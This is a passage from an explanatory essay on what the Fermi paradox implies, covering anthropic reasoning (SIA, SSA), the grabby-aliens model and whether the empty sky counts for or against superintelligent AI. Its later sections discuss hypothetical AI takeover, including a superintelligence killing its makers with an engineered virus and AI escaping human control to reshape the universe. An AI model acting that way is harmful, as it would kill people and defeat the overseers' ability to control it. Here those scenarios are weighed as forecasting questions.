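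Sandberg and colleagues then treated the real factors in the same way, drawing each at random from the published estimates. The expected number of civilisations was below one in 30% of cases, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. They also chose their own distributions. The most important is for how often life begins on a habitable planet, which is so uncertain that they gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They set its median at one origin of life per planet, which favours the existence of aliens. With their distributions, the mean number of civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32.

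| Evidence taken into account | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisations at 1,000 nearby stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisations within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide users of starlight in the Ĝ survey | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row has by far the largest effect, but it assumes that civilisations can settle the galaxy and that we would notice if they did. Someone who doubts either assumption should choose a figure between the first row and the last.

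The results also depend on the very wide distribution assumed for the origin of life. Making its median ten orders of magnitude more optimistic changes little, because the pessimistic tail extends much further than that. But if chemists found an easy route from simple molecules to living cells, most of that tail would disappear, and the case for being alone would have to rely on later steps.

Technology forecasts depend more on which estimates the silence changes. In the last row, nearly all of the change is in the most uncertain factor, the fraction of habitable planets with life, whose median drops from 0.64 to 3 in 10³⁸. The median lifetime of a detectable civilisation stays at about a million years. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct or that interstellar travel is impossible. They say this conclusion could change if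 our uncertainty about the past steps covered less than seven orders of magnitude.

In a simplified example, the past steps are either easy, so that 1 star in a million produces a civilisation like ours, or so hard that only 1 in 10³⁰ does. Independently, there is a 10% probability of a severe late filter, which lets through only 1 civilisation in 10²⁰. Without that filter, each civilisation has a 10% chance of expanding. With 10²¹ stars, the silence practically rules out only the combination of easy past steps and no late filter. If hard past steps had a prior probability of 50%, the probability of a late filter rises only from 10% to 18%. If their prior probability was 1%, it rises to 92%. People who disagree about what the silence means for our future may therefore be disagreeing about how hard the past biological steps were.

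### SIA and a filter in our future

Sandberg and colleagues draw no special conclusion from the fact that we exist. Under SIA, however, our existence is strong evidence that the past steps were easy. Grace (2010) applies this to Hanson's argument in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*. If many civilisations reach our stage and we see none that have expanded, the filter must lie mostly ahead of us. The blog post *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* gives a short version of this argument.

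The following two hypotheses predict equally empty skies.

| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that reach our stage | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 1,000 |
| Civilisations at our stage that expand | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10¹⁰ |
| Planets that produce an expanding civilisation | 1 in 10¹³ | 1 in 10¹³ |

The late filter implies a billion times as many civilisations like ours, so SIA favours it by a billion to one. Someone who was 99.9% sure of the early filter would then give it a chance of about one in a million. Their estimate of humanity's chance of expanding would fall from about 10% to about 1 in 10 million.

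SSA can also favour a late filter. Suppose the reference class is everyone who ever lives, and an expanding civilisation has 10²⁰ people while one that stops at our stage has 100 billion. SSA then shifts the odds towards a late filter by about 90 million to one, because with an early filter nearly everybody would live in a large civilisation, as in Olum's calculation. But if the reference class includes only people at our stage, and the universe is large enough to contain some on either hypothesis, SSA favours neither. Grace finds that SIA and Neal's method reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction, while the result under SSA depends on the details.

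The simplest reply is to reject SIA, which here outweighs almost any amount of biological evidence. Another is that SIA, if we accept it, favours even more strongly universes full of simulated people who believe they are living in our time. Only civilisations that survive could run enormous numbers of such simulations, so SIA no longer favours a universe in which everyone fails early. Tristan Cook, who wrote Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, reports in a forum discussion of that work that SIA does not imply doom once the model includes simulations. However, people inside a simulation may still never reach the stars, because its owners could turn it off.

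A third reply accepts SIA but finds a milder filter. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, consider civilisations that spread from galaxy to galaxy. Let q be the chance that a civilisation at our stage expands and v the speed at which it does so. They start with almost no idea how common civilisations are, spreading their probability evenly over many orders of magnitude. SIA and the fact that nobody has occupied our region then change the forecaster's prior probabilities as follows:

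P(q) becomes proportional to P(q) / q

P(v) becomes proportional to P(v) / v³

Civilisations like ours can be more common without filling all the space if few of them expand or if they expand slowly, so someone who thought q equally likely to be 50% or 5% should now give the higher value a probability of only 9%. This fall is much less drastic than the one in the two-filter example, because this person never considered a chance as low as 1 in 10¹⁰.

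The effect on speed is larger. Someone who thought top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light equally likely should now favour the lower one by 729 to 1. Olson and Ord call this a near-term technological prediction that could turn out false, and compare it with Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny spacecraft to the stars at 20% of the speed of light. A telescope survey could weaken the prediction even if it found nothing. Slowly expanding civilisations would be visible long before they arrived, so seeing none is evidence against them. On Olson and Ord's equations, a perfect survey of everything whose light has reached us would cancel the shift in speed, but the Ĝ survey covered only 100,000 galaxies, far short of that.

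*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* shows that SIA favours hypotheses on which civilisations are common, while the silence counts against them. If civilisations appeared once in every 10¹⁰ stars, the observable universe would contain about a trillion of them and at least one would probably have reached us, so the silence practically rules this rate out. SIA favours a rate of one in 10²⁰ over one in 10³⁰ by ten billion to one. Using detailed distributions, the essay estimates that others will have colonised 95% of the space we could reach before we get there. It assumes that a civilisation at our stage has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of expanding, so it does not test more extreme late filters.

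### Grabby aliens

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson and three colleagues proposed a model in which civilisations are already filling the universe, although we see none of them. These "grabby" civilisations expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and stop only when they meet one another. No new civilisation like ours can appear in a region that a grabby one has taken.

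The model has three parameters. The first is the number of hard steps, which determines how steeply the chance of a civilisation appearing rises with time. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate. The second is how often grabby civilisations appear, and the third is how fast they expand.

We can estimate the second parameter from the date when our civilisation appeared. If a civilisation must pass several hard steps to appear, most should appear later than ours, on planets around small, long-lived stars. If such planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, fewer than 1% of all civilisations would typically have appeared by now. Even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years, six hard steps would put us among roughly the earliest 11%.

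Hanson and colleagues explain why we appeared so early by proposing a deadline. If grabby civilisations will soon occupy all the space, any civilisation that arises in an empty region must arise early. Hanson and colleagues assume that our date is typical of the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. Our date can serve as a sample even if our descendants never expand, as long as they had some chance of doing so.

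We can estimate how fast grabby civilisations expand from the fact that we don't see any. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that starts a billion light years away and spreads at half the speed of light reaches us a billion years after we could first have seen it. At 90% of the speed of light, it arrives only about 110 million years after. If grabby civilisations expand fast, they have already taken most of the places from which someone could see them. Hanson and colleagues conclude that these civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

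On these estimates, grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50% of the universe. They arise about once in a million galaxies, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. We could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. So an empty sky is compatible with very powerful technology for expansion, although the estimates don't give a date for any human technology.

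With six hard steps, the model also implies that if even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, we should expect more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for each one that becomes grabby. If another civilisation is active there now, and quiet civilisations last a million years, the ratio rises above ten million to one. Anyone who expects to find neighbours in our galaxy should therefore think that a civilisation like ours has very little chance of expanding.

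### Tests of the grabby model

The earliness argument is the most disputed part. If there were no hard steps, as Mills and colleagues proposed, the chance of a civilisation appearing would rise less steeply with time, and our early arrival would need much less explanation. Planets around small stars might also be unsuitable for complex life, in which case most of the civilisations supposed to arise after ours would never exist. Hanson and colleagues answer that this would require advanced life to follow a path much like the Earth's, but nobody has yet found life that took a different path.

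In the Center on Long-Term Risk's replication, the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. Using SSA and a prior similar to that of Sandberg and colleagues, Cook is about 85% confident that there are no grabby civilisations in the region our descendants could affect. Evidence that we are early counts against habitable planets around small stars, and without those planets there is little need for a deadline to explain why we are early. If Cook assumes that such planets are habitable, grabby civilisations become likely again. Under SIA, they are almost certain either way. In the possible world that fits the evidence best, about 2.5% of civilisations like ours become grabby, and those that already have hold 22% of the observable universe. Hanson replied in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, but he and Cook use different rules for reasoning from our position, and more astronomical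 data could not settle which rule is right.

Kipping's 2026 model leaves out hard steps, which avoids the dispute about them. It assumes that galaxies launch self-spreading machines at random, at a constant average rate λ, and that each launch starts a wave that makes the galaxies it reaches unavailable to observers like us. Waves that move at a tenth of the speed of light and could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang would fill half the universe by now if one galaxy in a million had ever launched one. At nearly the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. As the launch rate rises, the universe goes abruptly from nearly empty to nearly full. At the slower speed, one launch for every 10¹⁷ stars fills half the universe, and ten times as many launches fill 99.9%.

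Kipping does not conclude from our existence alone that launches must be rarer than this. The share of the universe that remains untouched is e^(−kλ), where k depends on the speed and the time available. In an infinite universe some untouched regions always remain, and under SSA it is no surprise that we live in one. Under SIA, if civilisations like ours appear in proportion to λ, the number that find themselves in untouched space is proportional to

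λ × e^(−kλ)

This weighting is largest when kλ = 1, meaning 63% of the universe is already full. Kipping calls it a heuristic, and it leaves out changes in the star formation rate, but it agrees with Cook's result that SIA favours a universe with many expanding civilisations.

Expansion may also be harder to see than the grabby model assumes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* accepts that old civilisations may spread but questions whether they would change the look of whole galaxies. If they would not, the empty sky would no longer show that they move fast, though distance or choice would still have to explain their absence from Earth. Astronomers can look for them in either case. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts the likely distance to such civilisations at around a billion light years. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) likewise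 recommends searching far from our galaxy if expansion is rare but thorough. Hanson and colleagues predict that if the changes are subtle and the speeds lower, the borders of occupied regions should form long circular arcs across the sky.

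## Does the silence count for or against superintelligent AI?

If superintelligence is possible, a civilisation much older than ours would probably have built it. Writers have used the absence of visible aliens to support three claims about AI: that it destroys the civilisations that build it, that powerful AI is infeasible or extremely rare, and that AI becomes powerful but does not expand in ways that others could see. These claims imply very different forecasts for Earth, but the absence of visible aliens is consistent with all three. It is also consistent with hardly any other civilisations having existed, in which case it has no bearing on AI.

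### Garrett's two explanations

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) argues that AI destroys civilisations before they can settle other planets. AI could surpass people within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or centuries. A civilisation therefore faces the dangers of AI while all its members live on one planet. Rival groups might put AI in charge of weapons, and its rapid decisions could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war. A superintelligence might also find its makers a nuisance and release an engineered virus. Garrett estimates that civilisations typically transmit radio signals for only 100 to 200 years, and uses this figure in the Drake equation.

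| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New planets suitable for life in our galaxy each year | 0.1 | Astronomy, fairly well established |
| Fraction that produce a technical civilisation | 0.1 | Optimistic assumption; biologists suggest far lower values |
| Years for which a civilisation transmits | 100 to 200 | Expected pace of AI and space travel on Earth |
| Civilisations transmitting now | 1 to 2 | Product of the three values above |

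Only the last value is a result. Garrett points out that it is consistent with the failure of radio searches, but so are much larger numbers. Astronomers could detect ordinary radio emissions like ours from only about one in 100 million of the galaxy's stars. If a million civilisations were transmitting, there would be only about a 1% chance that any was close enough to detect. On the same optimistic assumptions, a million civilisations would mean that each transmits for 100 million years. The searches are therefore very weak evidence for a lifetime of 200 years. Using that lifetime as evidence about AI on Earth would also be circular, because it comes from expectations about AI on Earth.

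A year later, Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, reached much the same number from a nearly opposite story. Here civilisations may be "abundant and long-lived", but AI speeds up their technology so much that they soon stop using anything we can detect. Suppose a civilisation's technology doubles in capability every D years, and improves a millionfold between the time we could first detect it and the time we no longer can. A millionfold improvement takes about 20 doublings, so

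years for which we could detect it ≈ 20 × D

With a doubling time of 100 years, the civilisation is detectable for 2,000 years. With a doubling time of five years, it is detectable for 100 years, and the Drake equation again gives about one detectable civilisation in the galaxy. With a doubling time of one year, it is detectable for only 20 years.

We can't tell from the radio searches which of these explanations is right. The second explains a lack of radio signals better than a lack of waste heat, because structures that collect a star's light could last for millions of years. Garrett recommends looking for such structures.

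### An AI that outlives its makers

Lewis, in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, raises a simple objection to the idea that AI takeover explains the empty sky: if hostile AI had wiped out many civilisations like ours, we should be able to see the AI, or it should already have destroyed us. Takeover removes the AI's makers but leaves the AI, which may be better at expanding than they were. Garrett accepts that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy.

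Garrett's optimistic assumptions make this problem worse. They imply one new civilisation every century, or 50 million in the past 5 billion years. If one in a million left an AI that went on to expand, the galaxy would have seen 50 expansions. The disaster can explain the silence only if it almost always stops the machines as well as their makers.

The forum post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") notes that this makes two common fears conflict. Someone confident that most of the Great Filter lies ahead should expect few civilisations to produce an expanding AI, while someone who thinks an expanding AI is the main danger should conclude that most of the filter is behind us.

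Miller, in *When two existential risks are better than one*, models a case where at most one of these dangers can be real, and finds that convincing evidence for both could be better news than convincing evidence for one. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 25% chance that a filter lies ahead, a 25% chance that hostile AI is the danger, and a 50% chance that neither is. Suppose also that our methods of detecting danger are equally likely to be perfect or useless, and that useless methods raise each alarm half the time, whatever the truth. If only the AI alarm sounds, the chance that neither danger is real falls to 25%. If both sound, the methods must be useless, so the chance returns to 50%.

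### When takeover could leave an empty sky

The objection fails if the AI is destroyed along with its makers. A nuclear war fought with AI-controlled weapons could destroy both if it happened before machines could run power stations and chip factories without people. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues more generally that general intelligence produces threats to the species that has it, and that artificial general intelligence may have the same problem. The evidence for this comes from only one species, which has not gone extinct. An AI with copies around several stars would also be hard to destroy in a single accident, so the machines would have to fail before they spread that far.

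The objection also fails if AI has no reason to spread. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) reports simulations in which AI comes to dominate the Milky Way in most cases, and suggests that such an AI would consider us neither a threat nor a resource and leave us alone. But an AI that ignored us could still be visible. Staying at home would hide it, though this explains the silence less well as the number of AIs grows, because all of them would have to stay at home. The same is true of civilisations that decide against sending probes.

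If travel between stars is infeasible even for machines, hostile AI could be common and we would see nothing. An AI could also expand so fast that hardly anybody would see it before it arrived, as in the grabby aliens model. If such AIs left no survivors, our not having seen one would be weak evidence against them. Our survival would still count against such AIs being common if Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow.

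### Which possibilities lose probability

A hypothetical forecaster gives equal probability to four outcomes for advanced AI and assumes that every civilisation has the same outcome. If AI expands visibly and older civilisations have existed near enough for us to notice the results, there is only a 1% chance of seeing nothing. In every other case the sky is certain to look empty. The table shows the forecaster's probabilities after seeing an empty sky, starting from either a 30% or a 99% chance that such civilisations have existed. The last column applies SIA to the 30% case, assuming that civilisations like ours are a billion times as numerous if those older ones have existed.

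| Outcome for advanced AI | Before | After, 30% case | After, 99% case | After, 30% case with SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expands visibly, with or without its makers | 25% | 19% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Perishes with its makers | 25% | 27% | 33% | 33% |
| Nobody ever builds it | 25% | 27% | 33% | 33% |
| Stays at home or spreads unseen | 25% | 27% | 33% | 33% |

The silence counts against visible expansion but doesn't help to choose among the other three outcomes. How much it counts depends on how common the forecaster thought civilisations were. The third row also assumes that nobody expands without advanced AI. If simpler probes were enough for expansion, the silence would be evidence against that row too.

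The forum post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* uses this kind of reasoning to reject the fear that AI will consume resources without limit. The post argues that unless we are unique, something must stop growth like ours, and that self-destruction could do so but an endlessly expanding AI could not. The argument depends mostly on the condition "unless we are unique", since the forecaster in the 30% column still gives visible expansion a 19% chance.

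The silence also doesn't distinguish friendly AI from hostile AI, because either would be visible if it rebuilt whole galaxies. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a suggestion by Miller and Felton that if many civilisations had tried to build a friendly AI and lost control of it, some of the results should have left traces. The lack of traces is therefore evidence that this has not happened repeatedly. They add that earlier civilisations may have avoided trying because they found it too difficult or too dangerous. The simpler explanation is that there were few earlier civilisations, in which case the missing traces are not evidence about how hard friendly AI is.

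### Grace's inference and the reply from simulations

Grace's blog post *sia says ai is no big threat* applies SIA to an "AI explosion", in which an AI escapes human control and reshapes much of the reachable universe. If that happens here, our star will have passed the entire Great Filter. Since nobody else nearby seems to have done so, all of the filter's strength would have to lie in steps already behind us, and civilisations like ours would be extremely rare.

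SIA favours a low chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to an AI explosion, for the same reason that it favours a late filter. If only one in a million does so, rather than all of them, the empty sky is compatible with a million times as many civilisations like ours, so SIA favours the lower chance by a million to one.

Grace adds that SSA leads to opposite conclusions depending on the reference class. If the class includes AIs, an explosion becomes very unlikely, much as in Pereira's argument from the fact that we are human. If it includes only people, the doomsday argument makes an explosion more likely, because an explosion would explain why few people come after us.

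The title of Grace's post is broader than its argument, which concerns only AI that crosses interstellar space. A superintelligence that killed everyone on Earth and then broke down would not count as passing the filter, and SIA gives no reason to think such an AI unlikely.

Shulman and Bostrom reply in a footnote that the size of the effect depends on how much probability one gives other explanations of the filter. For example, if spacecraft cannot survive the trip between stars, civilisations like ours can be common however powerful their AI becomes. SIA could then favour that explanation without lowering the probability of powerful AI on Earth.

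Their other reply is that simulations may make the inference irrelevant, as they may for any late filter. Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* gives a fuller version, based on interviews with Shulman. If a civilisation that fills its galaxy simulated a trillion times as many people in our apparent position as could live on planets whose civilisations fail to expand, SIA would favour expansion over universal failure by a trillion to one. SIA then favours hypotheses in which enough civilisations expand to use most of the available resources, and it favours them about equally however many other civilisations fail.

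Shulman and Bostrom also point out that advanced AI would make such simulations easier to run, so SIA would independently favour the feasibility of AI. This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts SIA, because Grace's inference already relies on the number of observers outweighing other evidence. But it supports the feasibility of AI only in the world that runs the simulations. Xu and Shulman do not endorse SIA.

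### Quiet machines

Three proposed explanations for the silence, all from 2026, are based on what AI would do in space. Sergey Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* places the main obstacle before the stage at which machines can mine, manufacture, repair themselves and launch probes without regular help from their home planet. Ivliev thinks humanity might reach this stage in 50 to 200 years, but calls the estimate a heuristic.

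After that stage, interstellar probes become easy to launch. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a solar collector one kilometre square could gather in space within hours. Ivliev counts roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years, so a civilisation launching one probe a year could send one to each in about 10,000 years. Distant backups would protect its knowledge against a local disaster, so at least some civilisations should want them. Ivliev expects them to choose small, slow machines that produce little waste heat.

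Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* presents Ivliev's argument as the idea that aliens have left exploration to AI, but Ivliev mainly claims that no old civilisation able to do so arose near enough to reach us.

Ivliev suggests looking for small, inactive artefacts on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits, and for weak anomalies on nearby planets. Finding an artefact would refute the claim that nobody reached us and support the claim that machines spread quietly. If a thorough search found nothing, that would support the first claim but leave the second untested. The quieter the machines are, the less we can conclude from not having seen them. Few people have searched for such artefacts, so the lack of finds so far is weak evidence for an obstacle before the age of autonomous space industry.

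Sergey Popov argued in a Russian science newspaper in May 2026 that advanced civilisations will leave more strategic decisions to AI. According to Ivliev, Popov thinks that people want to settle the galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, and that a rational AI would drop the project. Ivliev replies that rationality depends on one's goals, and that an AI meant to preserve life or knowledge might well approve of backups around other stars.

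Popov's idea predicts the same empty sky as many others, so finding nothing hardly tests it. Finding machines spreading through space would count heavily against it. On Earth, the idea suggests that organisations that rely on AI for strategy should lose interest in expensive space projects. So far, demand for AI has instead encouraged such projects, with SpaceX announcing plans for up to a million satellites carrying AI computers. This is only slight evidence against Popov, because people made those plans and the satellites would stay near Earth.

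Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that intelligent species die out because they have too few children. In Dougan's main forecast, fertility settles at about 1.35 children per woman, the population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, and fewer than 10,000 people remain shortly after the year 3000. Dougan argues that machines would not carry on after us because they will never become conscious and will stop working once nobody needs them. The main evidence for this claim is the absence of machines colonising the galaxy.

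That inference has two gaps. An unconscious machine could follow instructions to build and launch more machines, and some of those could keep doing so after their makers had died. The absence of such machines could also mean that few civilisations ever existed. Moreover, a population decline that takes a thousand years leaves plenty of time to build self-sustaining machines, so Dougan's explanation depends much more on machines remaining tools than on falling birth rates.

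Demographers can check Dougan's forecasts for Earth, including a global fertility rate of 1.5 in 2100. Even if those forecasts come true, they would not show that aliens follow the same path, or that no group on Earth will keep having larger families. Engineers could test the claim about machines more directly by seeing whether machines can maintain and supply themselves without people.

### Should a forecast for Earth change?

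The silence doesn't help predict when superintelligence will be built. From a great distance, a civilisation that built it 50 years after its first computer would look the same as one that took 500. The forecasters who moved their estimates to 2027 did so because of measured progress at an AI company, which is evidence that a telescope survey could not have provided.

The table's rough figures make the silence weak evidence that advanced AI is infeasible. In the 30% case, an empty sky is about 1.1 times as likely if nobody can build advanced AI as it is on average across the other three outcomes. Suppose the evidence from today's AI systems favours feasibility by 10 to 1, as in the earlier example for human-level AI. The silence lowers these odds to about 9 to 1 in the 30% case, and to about 6.7 to 1 in the 99% case or under SIA without simulations. A forecaster's uncertainty about how to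 weigh the direct evidence is probably larger than either change.

The silence shouldn't reassure anyone about the danger from AI either. It lowers the probability of AI that conquers galaxies, but an AI could kill everyone on Earth without leaving the planet. Garrett's call for AI regulation needs support from evidence about AI systems and the people who use them, because the Drake calculation assumes the danger it is meant to illustrate.

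The silence matters more to a forecast of whether AI from Earth will settle other galaxies. It should lower that forecast a great deal for someone confident that older civilisations were common, but hardly at all for someone who thinks life rarely begins. In either case, progress towards machines that can work without us is easier to study on Earth. Ivliev notes that no existing system can copy or repair itself in space without supplies from Earth.
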